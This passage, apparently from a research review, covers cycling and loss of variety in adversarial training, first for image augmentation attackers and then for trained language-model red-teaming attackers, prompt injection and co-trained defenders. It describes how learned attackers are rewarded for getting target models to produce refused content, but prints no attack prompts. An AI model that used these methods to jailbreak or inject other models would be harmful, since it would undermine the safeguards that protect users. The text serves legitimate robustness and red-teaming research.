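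Such tests need to cover many rounds. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) alternately trains an attacker and a detector on a simulated system for sharing encryption keys, and measures how well the detector catches a newly trained attacker. Five rounds were too few to distinguish a cycle from slow convergence, but a 20-round experiment established that the two networks were not converging.

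### How a cycle starts and what can stop it

Suppose an attacker can either rotate images or darken them, and training can produce three classifiers with these losses.

| Classifier | Loss on rotated images | Loss on darkened images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the attacker rotates images, training on them produces classifier A. The attacker then switches to darkening, which raises the loss to 2.0, and training produces classifier B. Rotation now works again. Classifier C would keep the loss at 0.6 under either attack, but training never reaches it because A or B always does better against the latest attack alone.

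Experience replay is meant to end this cycle by taking a share $r$ of the training images from the previous attack. When darkening is the current attack, B then has a mean loss of $0.2(1-r)+2.0r=0.2+1.8r$, while C still has 0.6. Training therefore favors C once $r$ exceeds about 22%, and the cycle ends.

A large enough entropy bonus can have the same effect. Against classifier A, an attacker with a bonus of weight $\lambda$ rotates with probability $1/(1+e^{1.8/\lambda})$. With $\lambda=1$ it rotates 14% of the time, which is too little to keep training from moving on to B. With $\lambda=2$ it rotates 29% of the time, and training settles on C.

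*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that a linear classifier can cycle indefinitely during adversarial training. In the paper's synthetic experiment, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each of 2,000 weak features has a mean of $0.01y$. The attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.02. If the classifier gives a feature positive weight, the attacker shifts it by $-0.02y$, so its mean becomes $-0.01y$. Training on the shifted data gives the feature negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original feature by $+0.02y$, so its mean becomes $0.03y$ and training makes the weight positive again.

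Another feature matched the label 70% of the time, and the attacker could not reverse it. The classifier from alternating training still relied on the weak features and scored 100% on clean data and 0% under attack. Balcan and colleagues also trained a classifier on a formula for the worst shift, which let each update account for how the attack would change in response. This classifier relied mainly on the feature the attacker could not reverse and scored 70% with and without the attack.

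They found a similar difference when separating zeros from ones in MNIST, but its size depended on how many gradient steps the classifier took before the attacker changed. With one step per round, the two training methods were about equally robust. With two steps, the robust accuracy of alternating training was about ten points lower than with one, and with three steps it was almost twenty points lower. This suggests that training is more likely to cycle when the attacker stays fixed for many classifier updates than when it changes at every step. But the experiments used only linear classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to deep networks.

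### Why old attacks remain useful

Balcan and colleagues' game does have a stable solution. The attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.01, half the allowed amount, which makes the feature's mean zero, so the classifier doesn't use it. The shift then no longer increases the loss. But if the attacker stopped, the feature would become useful again, the classifier would start using it again, and the cycle would restart.

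Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters* that no stable pair of one classifier and one attack exists if the attacker is penalized even slightly for unnecessary changes. This is consistent with Balcan and colleagues' result, because a penalized attacker would give up the shift that keeps their game stable. Rewarding an augmentation policy for high loss creates a similar incentive to drop rotations once the classifier handles them well, even if the classifier needs them to stay robust.

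Letting both the attacker and the classifier randomize can restore stability. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with points on a line. All points with label −1 lie at 0, while those with label +1 are split equally between positions −1 and +1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. Of the two classifiers in the example, one outputs +1 only below −½ and the other only above ½.

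Against either classifier alone, the attacker can make every answer wrong. If the system picks between the classifiers at random, the error falls to 75%, because the attacker has to move the points at 0 left or right before it knows which classifier will answer. If it always moves them right, the system can switch to the left-hand classifier and lower the error to 50%. If it moves them left or right at random, the error stays at 75% whatever the system does. (With more classifiers to choose from, the system could do better. One that always answered −1 would be wrong only half the time.)

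Meunier and colleagues prove more generally that approximate equilibria exist when both sides can randomize. They also show that an attacker never needs to randomize against a fixed classifier. Concentration is therefore optimal against the current classifier, but may not be against one that will adapt.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the existence of an equilibrium doesn't mean training will find it, but it also gives a reason to expect that a limited archive of attackers can be enough. In a finite game, a mixture of on the order of $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ strategies comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result against $n$ opposing strategies. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a standard version of the bound gives about 700 attackers for a million classifiers and about 1,000 for a billion. But the proof draws those attackers from the optimal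 mixture, and attackers saved during training may be a much worse selection.

### Adversarial Noise Training

The most detailed image experiment on these problems is Adversarial Noise Training, which Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. The attacker is a small generator $g_\phi$ that turns Gaussian noise $z$ into a different kind of noise. It maximizes

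$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(\text{clip}(x+g_\phi(z))),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \|g_\phi(z)\|_2=\epsilon,$$

where clipping keeps colour values in the valid range. Every sample is rescaled to the same overall size $\epsilon$, so the generator can't raise the loss simply by adding more noise.

The generator never receives the image, so it is an input-independent attacker. It has only 983 weights, in four convolutional layers whose filters each cover a single pixel. Each pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours' and follows the same distribution across the picture. The generator can change the shape of that distribution, for example by making most pixels change little and a few change a lot, but it can't produce spatial patterns.

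Rusak and colleagues measured the strength of an attack by drawing a noise sample for each ImageNet test image and scaling it up until the classifier made a mistake. For a standard ResNet-50, the median size needed was 39.0 with Gaussian noise, 39.1 with uniform noise and 16.2 with learned noise. The learned noise needed to be only about 42% as large as the other two, even though its generator did not take the image as input.

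Repeated runs give some idea of how often generators stop at weaker local maxima. Rusak and colleagues trained four new generators with different random seeds against each finished classifier. Against the standard classifier, the required noise size was 15.7 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so all four found about equally damaging noise. Against a classifier trained on Gaussian noise, it was 31.8 ± 3.9, a relative spread about three times as large, so some of these generators probably did stop at weaker maxima. Against a classifier from Adversarial Noise Training, new generators needed a size of 95.4 ± 5.7, so its robustness wasn't limited to the generators it had trained with.

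### Replay and restarts in the same experiment

Adversarial Noise Training fine-tunes a pretrained ResNet-50 for 80 epochs, alternating between updating the classifier and the generator. Rusak and colleagues added two remedies.

- For replay, they save the generator at regular intervals. Half of each batch consists of clean images, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from randomly chosen earlier ones. Two fifths of the noisy images therefore come from older attacks.
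- For restarts, they stop joint training every third of an epoch, train a new generator from scratch against the current classifier, and replace the old one with it. Over 80 epochs this produces about 240 generators.

Plots of the learned noise distributions showed that the generator had settled on clearly different ones over the course of training. Each generator produced only one kind of noise, but the kind varied across the series.

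The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, first over all 15 corruptions and then without the three noise corruptions. Rusak and colleagues chose the strength of the Gaussian noise based on its results on ImageNet-C and gave the learned noise the same average size.

| Training | All corruptions (%) | Without noise corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise of tuned strength | 49.4 | 47.1 |
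| Adversarial Noise Training | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| The same without replay | 48.9 | 46.5 |

Tuned Gaussian noise, which involves no attacker, provides 10.2 of the 11.9 points gained. The generator adds the other 1.7, but only with replay. Without replay, the classifier does worse than the one trained on Gaussian noise.

Most of the 1.7 points come from the noise corruptions, where accuracy rises by about seven points each. On the other twelve, the advantage over Gaussian noise is 0.6 points. This could easily be chance, because the table has no error margins and changing the size of the generator moved the score between 46.6% and 47.7%. The advantage also seems to disappear when both methods are combined with stylized images, which have the textures of paintings. The published results for the twelve corruptions then average about 50.5% both with Gaussian noise and with a generator that can also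 produce small local patterns. On MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with similar corruptions, Gaussian and adversarial noise both reached 92.4%.

In another run, the classifier trained on noise drawn at random from the learned distributions and again reached 51.1% on all corruptions and 47.3% with noise corruptions excluded. The paper describes this run only briefly, but if the distributions came from a completed training run, the classifier seems to benefit mainly from varied noise and much less from training against each generator at the right moment.

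Rusak and colleagues call the restarts "crucial" but give no results without them. The run without replay presumably kept the restarts. If so, restarts alone were not enough to beat Gaussian noise. That would make sense if cycling was the problem, because training a generator from scratch against the current classifier does not push it to reproduce attacks that the classifier has recently learned to withstand.

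### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | What it mainly repairs | What it can leave unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Concentration on one attack | Cycling, if the bonus is small |
| Replay | Cycling | Attacks that no attacker has found yet |
| Restarts | Local maxima | Cycling |
| Several attackers at once | Missed maxima | Attackers that all learn the same attack |
| Limits on magnitude | Damage from the hardest transformations | Lack of variety |

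Entropy bonuses act on the attacker's probabilities, and a moderate one made classifiers more robust in Dong and colleagues' experiments. Theory also supports using them against cycling. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving system against a learned adversary that controls other traffic, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference distribution. If the reference is uniform, this penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus. The paper proves that alternating updates converge in an idealized version of the game, but the proof does not show how well the trained networks follow the theory.

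A more direct way to preserve variety is to set a minimum and maximum probability for every operation. An entropy bonus can't guarantee such a minimum. Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023) set these limits in *AROID*, where a policy network chooses for each image a flip, a crop, a colour or shape change, and a patch to erase. The objective penalizes only probabilities outside the limits. But the probabilities measure variety in the operations, not in the images they produce. If ten operations all make a picture slightly darker, choosing evenly among them gives high entropy and very similar images.

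Replay keeps old attacks in training whether or not they still raise the loss. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) extends this with an approximate form of fictitious play, a game theory method in which each side responds to all of its opponent's past moves. The attacker finds a single pattern that fools the classifier when added to any image. The classifier then trains on the original images and all patterns found so far. Each saved pattern takes only as much memory as one image.

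On CIFAR-10, this classifier withstood newly found patterns better than one from ordinary adversarial training, and lost less accuracy on clean images. However, the ordinary method trained on a separate perturbation for each image, because finding a new shared pattern for every batch would have taken too long. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from retaining old attacks and how much from training on shared patterns. The averaging rule also adapts slowly. In the tenth round, it gives the original images about 36% of the weight and the newest pattern less than 1%.

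*The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) restarts the classifier instead of the attacker. It trains a generator that takes an image as input for ten epochs, each against a network with new random weights, so that the generator can't specialize in one classifier's weaknesses. The generator is then frozen and used to train the real classifier. Freezing stops the generator from cycling, but it also prevents it from adapting to new weaknesses and means it always makes the same change to a given image. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier kept 48.83% accuracy under a multi-step gradient attack, compared with at most 13.73% for the other augmentation methods. Softer training labels may explain part of this lead, since they alone raised RandAugment's accuracy under a single-step attack from 6.37% to 43.48%. Under geometric changes, RandAugment did better, with 86.68% accuracy against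 83.69% for the generator. The paper doesn't measure how varied the generator's changes are.

Using several attackers helps only if they differ. Attackers trained with the same reward can all learn the same attack, so they need different designs, different classifiers to attack, or a reward for finding attacks the others miss. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tests the first two options on networks that detect faked images. Training on several attacks made with several networks improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but the benefit shrank when the test images came from a different dataset.

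Limits on magnitude don't prevent an attacker from settling on a few kinds of transformation, but they make this less harmful. Rusak and colleagues fix the size of the noise, while Suzuki uses a teacher's loss to keep images recognizable. In *AROID*, Li and colleagues reward an augmentation according to how much a pixel attack raises the loss on the augmented image. A blank picture gets almost no reward because its loss is already high before the pixel attack. They also subtract a penalty when the augmentation raises the loss of a separate classifier trained only on unaugmented images. The weight on this penalty controls how hard the augmented images can become, and Li and colleagues expect the best level of difficulty to differ between classifiers and training setups.

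## Evidence from trained attackers of language models

Researchers also train attackers against language models, the networks behind chatbots. The attacker, usually a language model itself, writes prompts meant to make a target model produce something its developers trained it to refuse, and it receives a reward when the target complies. Developers use such attackers for red-teaming, or looking for a system's failures before its users encounter them.

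As with images, an attacker can search for an effective prompt separately for each request or train a network to write such prompts directly. Because text is discrete, no useful gradient passes through it, so most of these trained networks learn from reward alone. In 2026 several groups also measured how the variety of attacks changed during training, which few of the image experiments did.

However, these attackers output prompts rather than transformation parameters. A grid can cover the three parameters of a rotation with a shift, but a prompt of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{94}$ forms. Nobody can compute the worst case, so the amortization gap of these attackers is unknown. Success rates only show how one search compares with another, and they depend on a separate network, the judge, which classifies answers as harmful or not.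 Prompts also have no magnitude to cap, so researchers instead reward those that read like ordinary text or stay close to the original request. A prompt that drifts away from the request, like an image shifted out of the frame, may earn a high reward without revealing the failure being tested for.

### From hours of search to seconds

In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write a suffix for any given request, which they describe as amortized optimization. Earlier methods either optimized a new suffix for each request or searched for one input-independent suffix that worked on all of them. The trained attacker needs one to two seconds per suffix, while the earlier searches took between 20 minutes and several hours. Not counting the attacker's training, they report a speed-up of about 800 times, far more than generators of pixel changes offered.

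Faster attacks also allow more attempts. The trained attacker could write 600 to 1,200 suffixes in 20 minutes, and keeping the best one would be worst-of-$k$ with learned proposals. Paulus and colleagues report that several attempts per request raised the success rate significantly. They also report higher success than two earlier optimization methods on openly available models. This doesn't show that the attacker came close to the worst case, because the earlier methods may have been far from it. Those methods also used one fixed suffix for requests outside the training set, so part of the trained attacker's advantage may come from adapting to each request.

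Policy-gradient training did not produce an effective attacker in these experiments. Paulus and colleagues therefore alternated between searching for better suffixes, starting from the attacker's own predictions, and training the attacker to reproduce the suffixes they found. Amos warns that an imitator may average two good answers into a bad one. This applies less to a language model, because it outputs probabilities for the next token and can give two good suffixes half the probability each.

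### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, tried to keep the attacks varied. They found that attackers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning often repeated a small set of similar prompts. Bonuses for novelty and entropy did not reliably solve this, since some attackers then produced varied prompts that rarely worked. Their alternative was a generative flow network, which learns to produce each prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to its reward $R(x)$. The loss for one prompt is

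$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the attacker's probability of writing the prompt and $Z$ is a trainable number. If this loss is zero for every prompt, then $\pi(x)=R(x)/Z$. The reward is

$$R(x)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_y[\log c(x,y)]\Big)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

$c(x,y)$ is the probability a toxicity classifier assigns to the target's answer $y$ being toxic, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of the prompt $x$ under an ordinary language model. For text, this training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, so the attacker's ideal distribution has the same exponential form as the image attackers', with $\beta$ as the bonus's weight.

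The variety of prompts again depends heavily on the weight $\beta$. Suppose two equally natural prompts always produce answers with toxicity probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. With $\beta=1$ the attacker writes the first 1.5 times as often as the second, but with $\beta=0.1$ it writes it about 58 times as often. Lee and colleagues found the right balance hard to set, so they added a second stage. They save every prompt that passes one threshold for toxicity and another for naturalness, then retrain the original language model on all the saved prompts equally. Small differences in reward therefore no longer matter once a prompt has passed both thresholds. The second stage takes less than 5% of the training time.

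They report more varied and more effective attacks than earlier methods on five target models. Models fine-tuned to refuse these attacks also withstood other trained attackers, and were more robust than models fine-tuned on those attackers' prompts. This would be expected if covering a wide range of attacks helps a defence.

According to *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026), even flow networks are prone to unstable training and mode collapse, and noisy rewards make both worse. The rewards are noisy partly because a target may answer the same prompt differently each time. The paper's version compares prompts in pairs, so $Z$ cancels and the attacker doesn't have to estimate it. It also masks unreliable rewards and discourages gibberish.

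### More success with fewer strategies

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains attackers with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task. For each harmful request, the attacker writes a group of eight prompts and a judge model scores the target's answers. The update makes prompts with above-average scores more likely. Zhang and colleagues' controller for image augmentation also learns by comparing eight samples, which are augmentation policies rather than prompts.

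Training raised a 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate on new requests against a frozen GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 79.1% when it could send one message, and from 59.1% to 90.0% when it could send up to five and adapt to the answers. The five-message attacks also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three models that the attacker had never trained against. Baluja and Fischer's image attackers, when trained against a single classifier, mostly failed on others, so these language models seem to share many more of their weaknesses than those classifiers did.

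Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained an attacker and a defender together, in alternating blocks of ten steps. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded against the defender fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of jailbreak prompts circulated online, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, compared with 10.3% for a rival co-training method. They suggest that the attacker's narrow range of attacks may explain this weakness, but they did not test this by training against a more varied attacker.

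Longer blocks did not make the defender less robust, although they had in Balcan and colleagues' experiments with linear classifiers. Over three random seeds, average attack success was the same on one benchmark and slightly higher on three others when switching after every step instead of every ten. These differences are mostly within the spread between seeds, so they don't favour either schedule by much.

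To study the narrowing, the team trained three single-message attackers for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1. The first had no special treatment. The second received an entropy bonus on its first five tokens, which set its strategy. The third used OPEFO, which rescales the training updates so that those that raise token entropy and those that lower it cancel out. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per request.

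| Measure | No treatment | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Successful attacks (%) | 83.9 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the attacks a little more varied but lowered their success rate by more than ten points. A 50% larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. OPEFO hardly changed anything, because the updates were already close to balanced. In the samples the researchers read, the untreated and OPEFO attackers almost always used the same kind of framing. The attacker with the bonus varied the surface details more but still relied on a few closely related strategies. The table doesn't include an untrained attacker, so we can't tell from it how much variety the training had removed.

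Entropy is a poor measure of strategic variety because it is computed over strings rather than strategies. An attacker that words one strategy in 100 equally likely ways has an entropy of $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats, while one that uses ten strategies equally often, with a single wording each, has only $\ln 10\approx2.3$. An entropy bonus would therefore favour the first attacker. Image policies have a similar problem, but language has far more ways to express the same attack.

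GRPO can also fail to encourage new strategies. If all eight prompts in a group use the same strategy, the comparison only ranks different wordings of it and doesn't reward the attacker for trying another. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding new strategies directly, or giving the attacker several different instructions during training.

The target never changed in this experiment, so cycling can't explain the narrowing, and replaying old attacks to a defender wouldn't have fixed it. As with images, training new attackers from different starting weights could have shown whether this attacker had found the best strategy available to it or become stuck on a weaker one.

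### Three runs with the same loss of variety

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, aimed to reproduce the narrowing and measure it against an untrained attacker. Each of three runs trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender for 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round. The attacker's reward depended only on success, and its instructions did not suggest any strategies.

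After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not trained on. A separate network turned every attack into a vector, so that attacks with similar content lay close together. Let $d_b$ be the average distance between the attacks for request $b$. The diversity score is

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}.$$

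A score of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training. The table gives results after the last of 24 attacker updates. Success is measured against the original, untrained defender.

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, before → after | 0.221 → 0.143 | 0.228 → 0.137 | 0.235 → 0.143 |
| Retention | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Retention for attacks of similar length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
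| First attack succeeds (%) | 4 → 73 | 0 → 58 | 0 → 81 |
| At least one of eight succeeds (%) | 15 → 100 | 23 → 100 | 19 → 100 |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their diversity while becoming much more successful. A second sample of attacks from the final attackers gave nearly the same diversity retention, at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The median success rate against the defenders training alongside the attackers rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, so the defenders didn't keep up.

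Part of the loss may come from the measure, because the attacks grew longer in every run and longer texts tend to lie closer together even before training. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the loss to about 30%, although this correction is rough because most late attacks in two of the runs fell into the longest group. Near-duplicates rose from less than 5% of attack pairs to between 13% and 21% by the end, which is still too few to conclude that the attackers had simply begun to copy themselves.

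Variety scores rose at first, to 1.41 after one update in Run 1 and to 1.66 after two in Run 2. They first dropped below 0.75 between the tenth and twelfth updates. Someone who checked only after the first few updates might have concluded that training made these attackers more varied.

Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families of strategy. Across the three runs, one family grew from none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes to 63% of successes in the last three updates. Run 1 ended with 79% of its successes in that family, while Run 3 spread most of its successes over four families, with 32% in the largest. Yet the two runs had nearly identical diversity scores. An attacker can evidently keep several strategies overall and still write similar attacks for any one request. Neither measure alone is enough to show whether an attacker has settled on a few kinds of attack.

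The agreement between the runs is good evidence that the narrowing didn't depend on one random seed. It is weaker evidence about other settings, since all three runs used the same 26 requests and Tava decided to stop training after seeing intermediate scores. No run used a frozen defender, so the experiment can't separate the effect of co-training from that of the reward. In Run 1, the family that dominated at the end had led continuously since the seventh update, which looks more like concentration than cycling, but twelve rounds may be too few to rule out a slower cycle.

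### A defence trained on two templates

A defence trained against a narrow attacker may have gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in language models that act for a user, for example by reading email or making payments. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the model retrieves, so that the model carries out the attacker's task.

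The researchers trained an attacker with GRPO against a four-billion-parameter model. The attacker earned a reward only if the model completed both the planted task and the user's own. The researchers then added its successful attacks to a training set of fixed attacks, together with examples of safe behaviour. The learned attacks concentrated on two templates.

| Training of the defended model | User tasks completed without attack (%) | Unfamiliar fixed attacks that succeed (%) | Genetic search succeeds (%) |
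|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| Fixed and learned attacks | 49.5 | 19.6 | 40.0 |
| The same, with reasoning about the user's task | 54.6 | 4.2 | 27.5 |

The trained model resisted attacks like those in its training set. It also did better on average against five unfamiliar families of fixed attack, although one family's success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The genetic search still succeeded in 40% of cases, down from 57.5% before the training. It is a form of per-example optimization that keeps revising its attacks according to their results on the defended model. Similarly, Hamm and Mehra's CIFAR-10 classifier withstood the network it had trained against but not a fresh gradient step.

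These percentages come from only 40 cases, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. The drop from 57.5% to 40% is a drop from 23 cases to 16. The researchers also didn't test an equally large but more varied training set, so the experiment doesn't prove that the two templates caused the remaining failures. The defender's own training seems to matter too, since teaching the model to check whether each action served the user's task cut the search's successes to 11 cases (last row of the table).

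### Rewarding variety directly

He and colleagues went on to reward new strategies instead of new strings. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and an algorithm condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of basic strategies. A judge then rates from 1 to 5 how well the dictionary explains a new attack. The attacker's bonus is

$$r_{\text{div}}=1-\frac{\text{rating}-1}{4},$$

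so a completely familiar strategy earns nothing and an unexplained one earns 1. Successful attacks that the dictionary explains poorly can enter it at the next update, after which repeating them earns a smaller bonus.

To test the bonus, the researchers divided the attacker's training into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each. They rated each phase's attacks against a fixed dictionary. Without the bonus, the average rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, rose from 0.797 to 0.860, so the attacks became more familiar. With the bonus, it fell from 0.777 to 0.659. The bonus clearly changed the attacker's behaviour, but its benefit to the defender is less certain. Without the bonus, an unfamiliar attack succeeded in 20% of cases against the first phase's defender and 25% against the last. With the bonus, its success rate fell from 50% to 20%. The final defender trained with the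 bonus was therefore five percentage points better than the final one trained without it, but no better than the first one trained without it.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) found that a simpler diversity bonus had mixed effects in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter attacker to pursue any harmful goal that a user describes, and tested it on both familiar and new goals. Their main training method, which used no diversity bonus, raised average success from 34% to 85% on familiar goals, but only from 21% to 29% on new ones. For some new goals, success peaked before training ended, which suggests that the attacker was overfitting to the familiar goals.

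The bonus rewarded attacks that differed from a stored set of the untrained model's attacks. In one training setup, it slightly lowered success on familiar goals, raised it on new ones, and made the successful attacks more varied than those of the untrained model. In the setup that had worked best without a bonus, adding it made training fail, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. Padmakumar and colleagues gave both parts of the reward equal weight and lacked the computing power to try other weights, which might prevent the failure. Because the bonus measures distance from the stored attacks rather than between new ones, an attacker could also earn it by producing attacks that are all alike but differ from the stored set.

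Even without the bonus, these attackers lost only a little variety, and the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks. In Tava's runs, by contrast, variety fell as success rose. The difference may come from the attackers' input. Padmakumar and colleagues gave their attacker a specific example of the goal and a suggested strategy each time, drawn from lists that a larger model had written. The attacker often followed the suggestion, so variety in the input carried over into the attacks. An image attacker could work the same way if the system drew the operation at random and the attacker chose only its direction and strength. The attacker could then still rotate a given photograph by the same angle every time, but it couldn't stop using colour shifts and use rotations instead.
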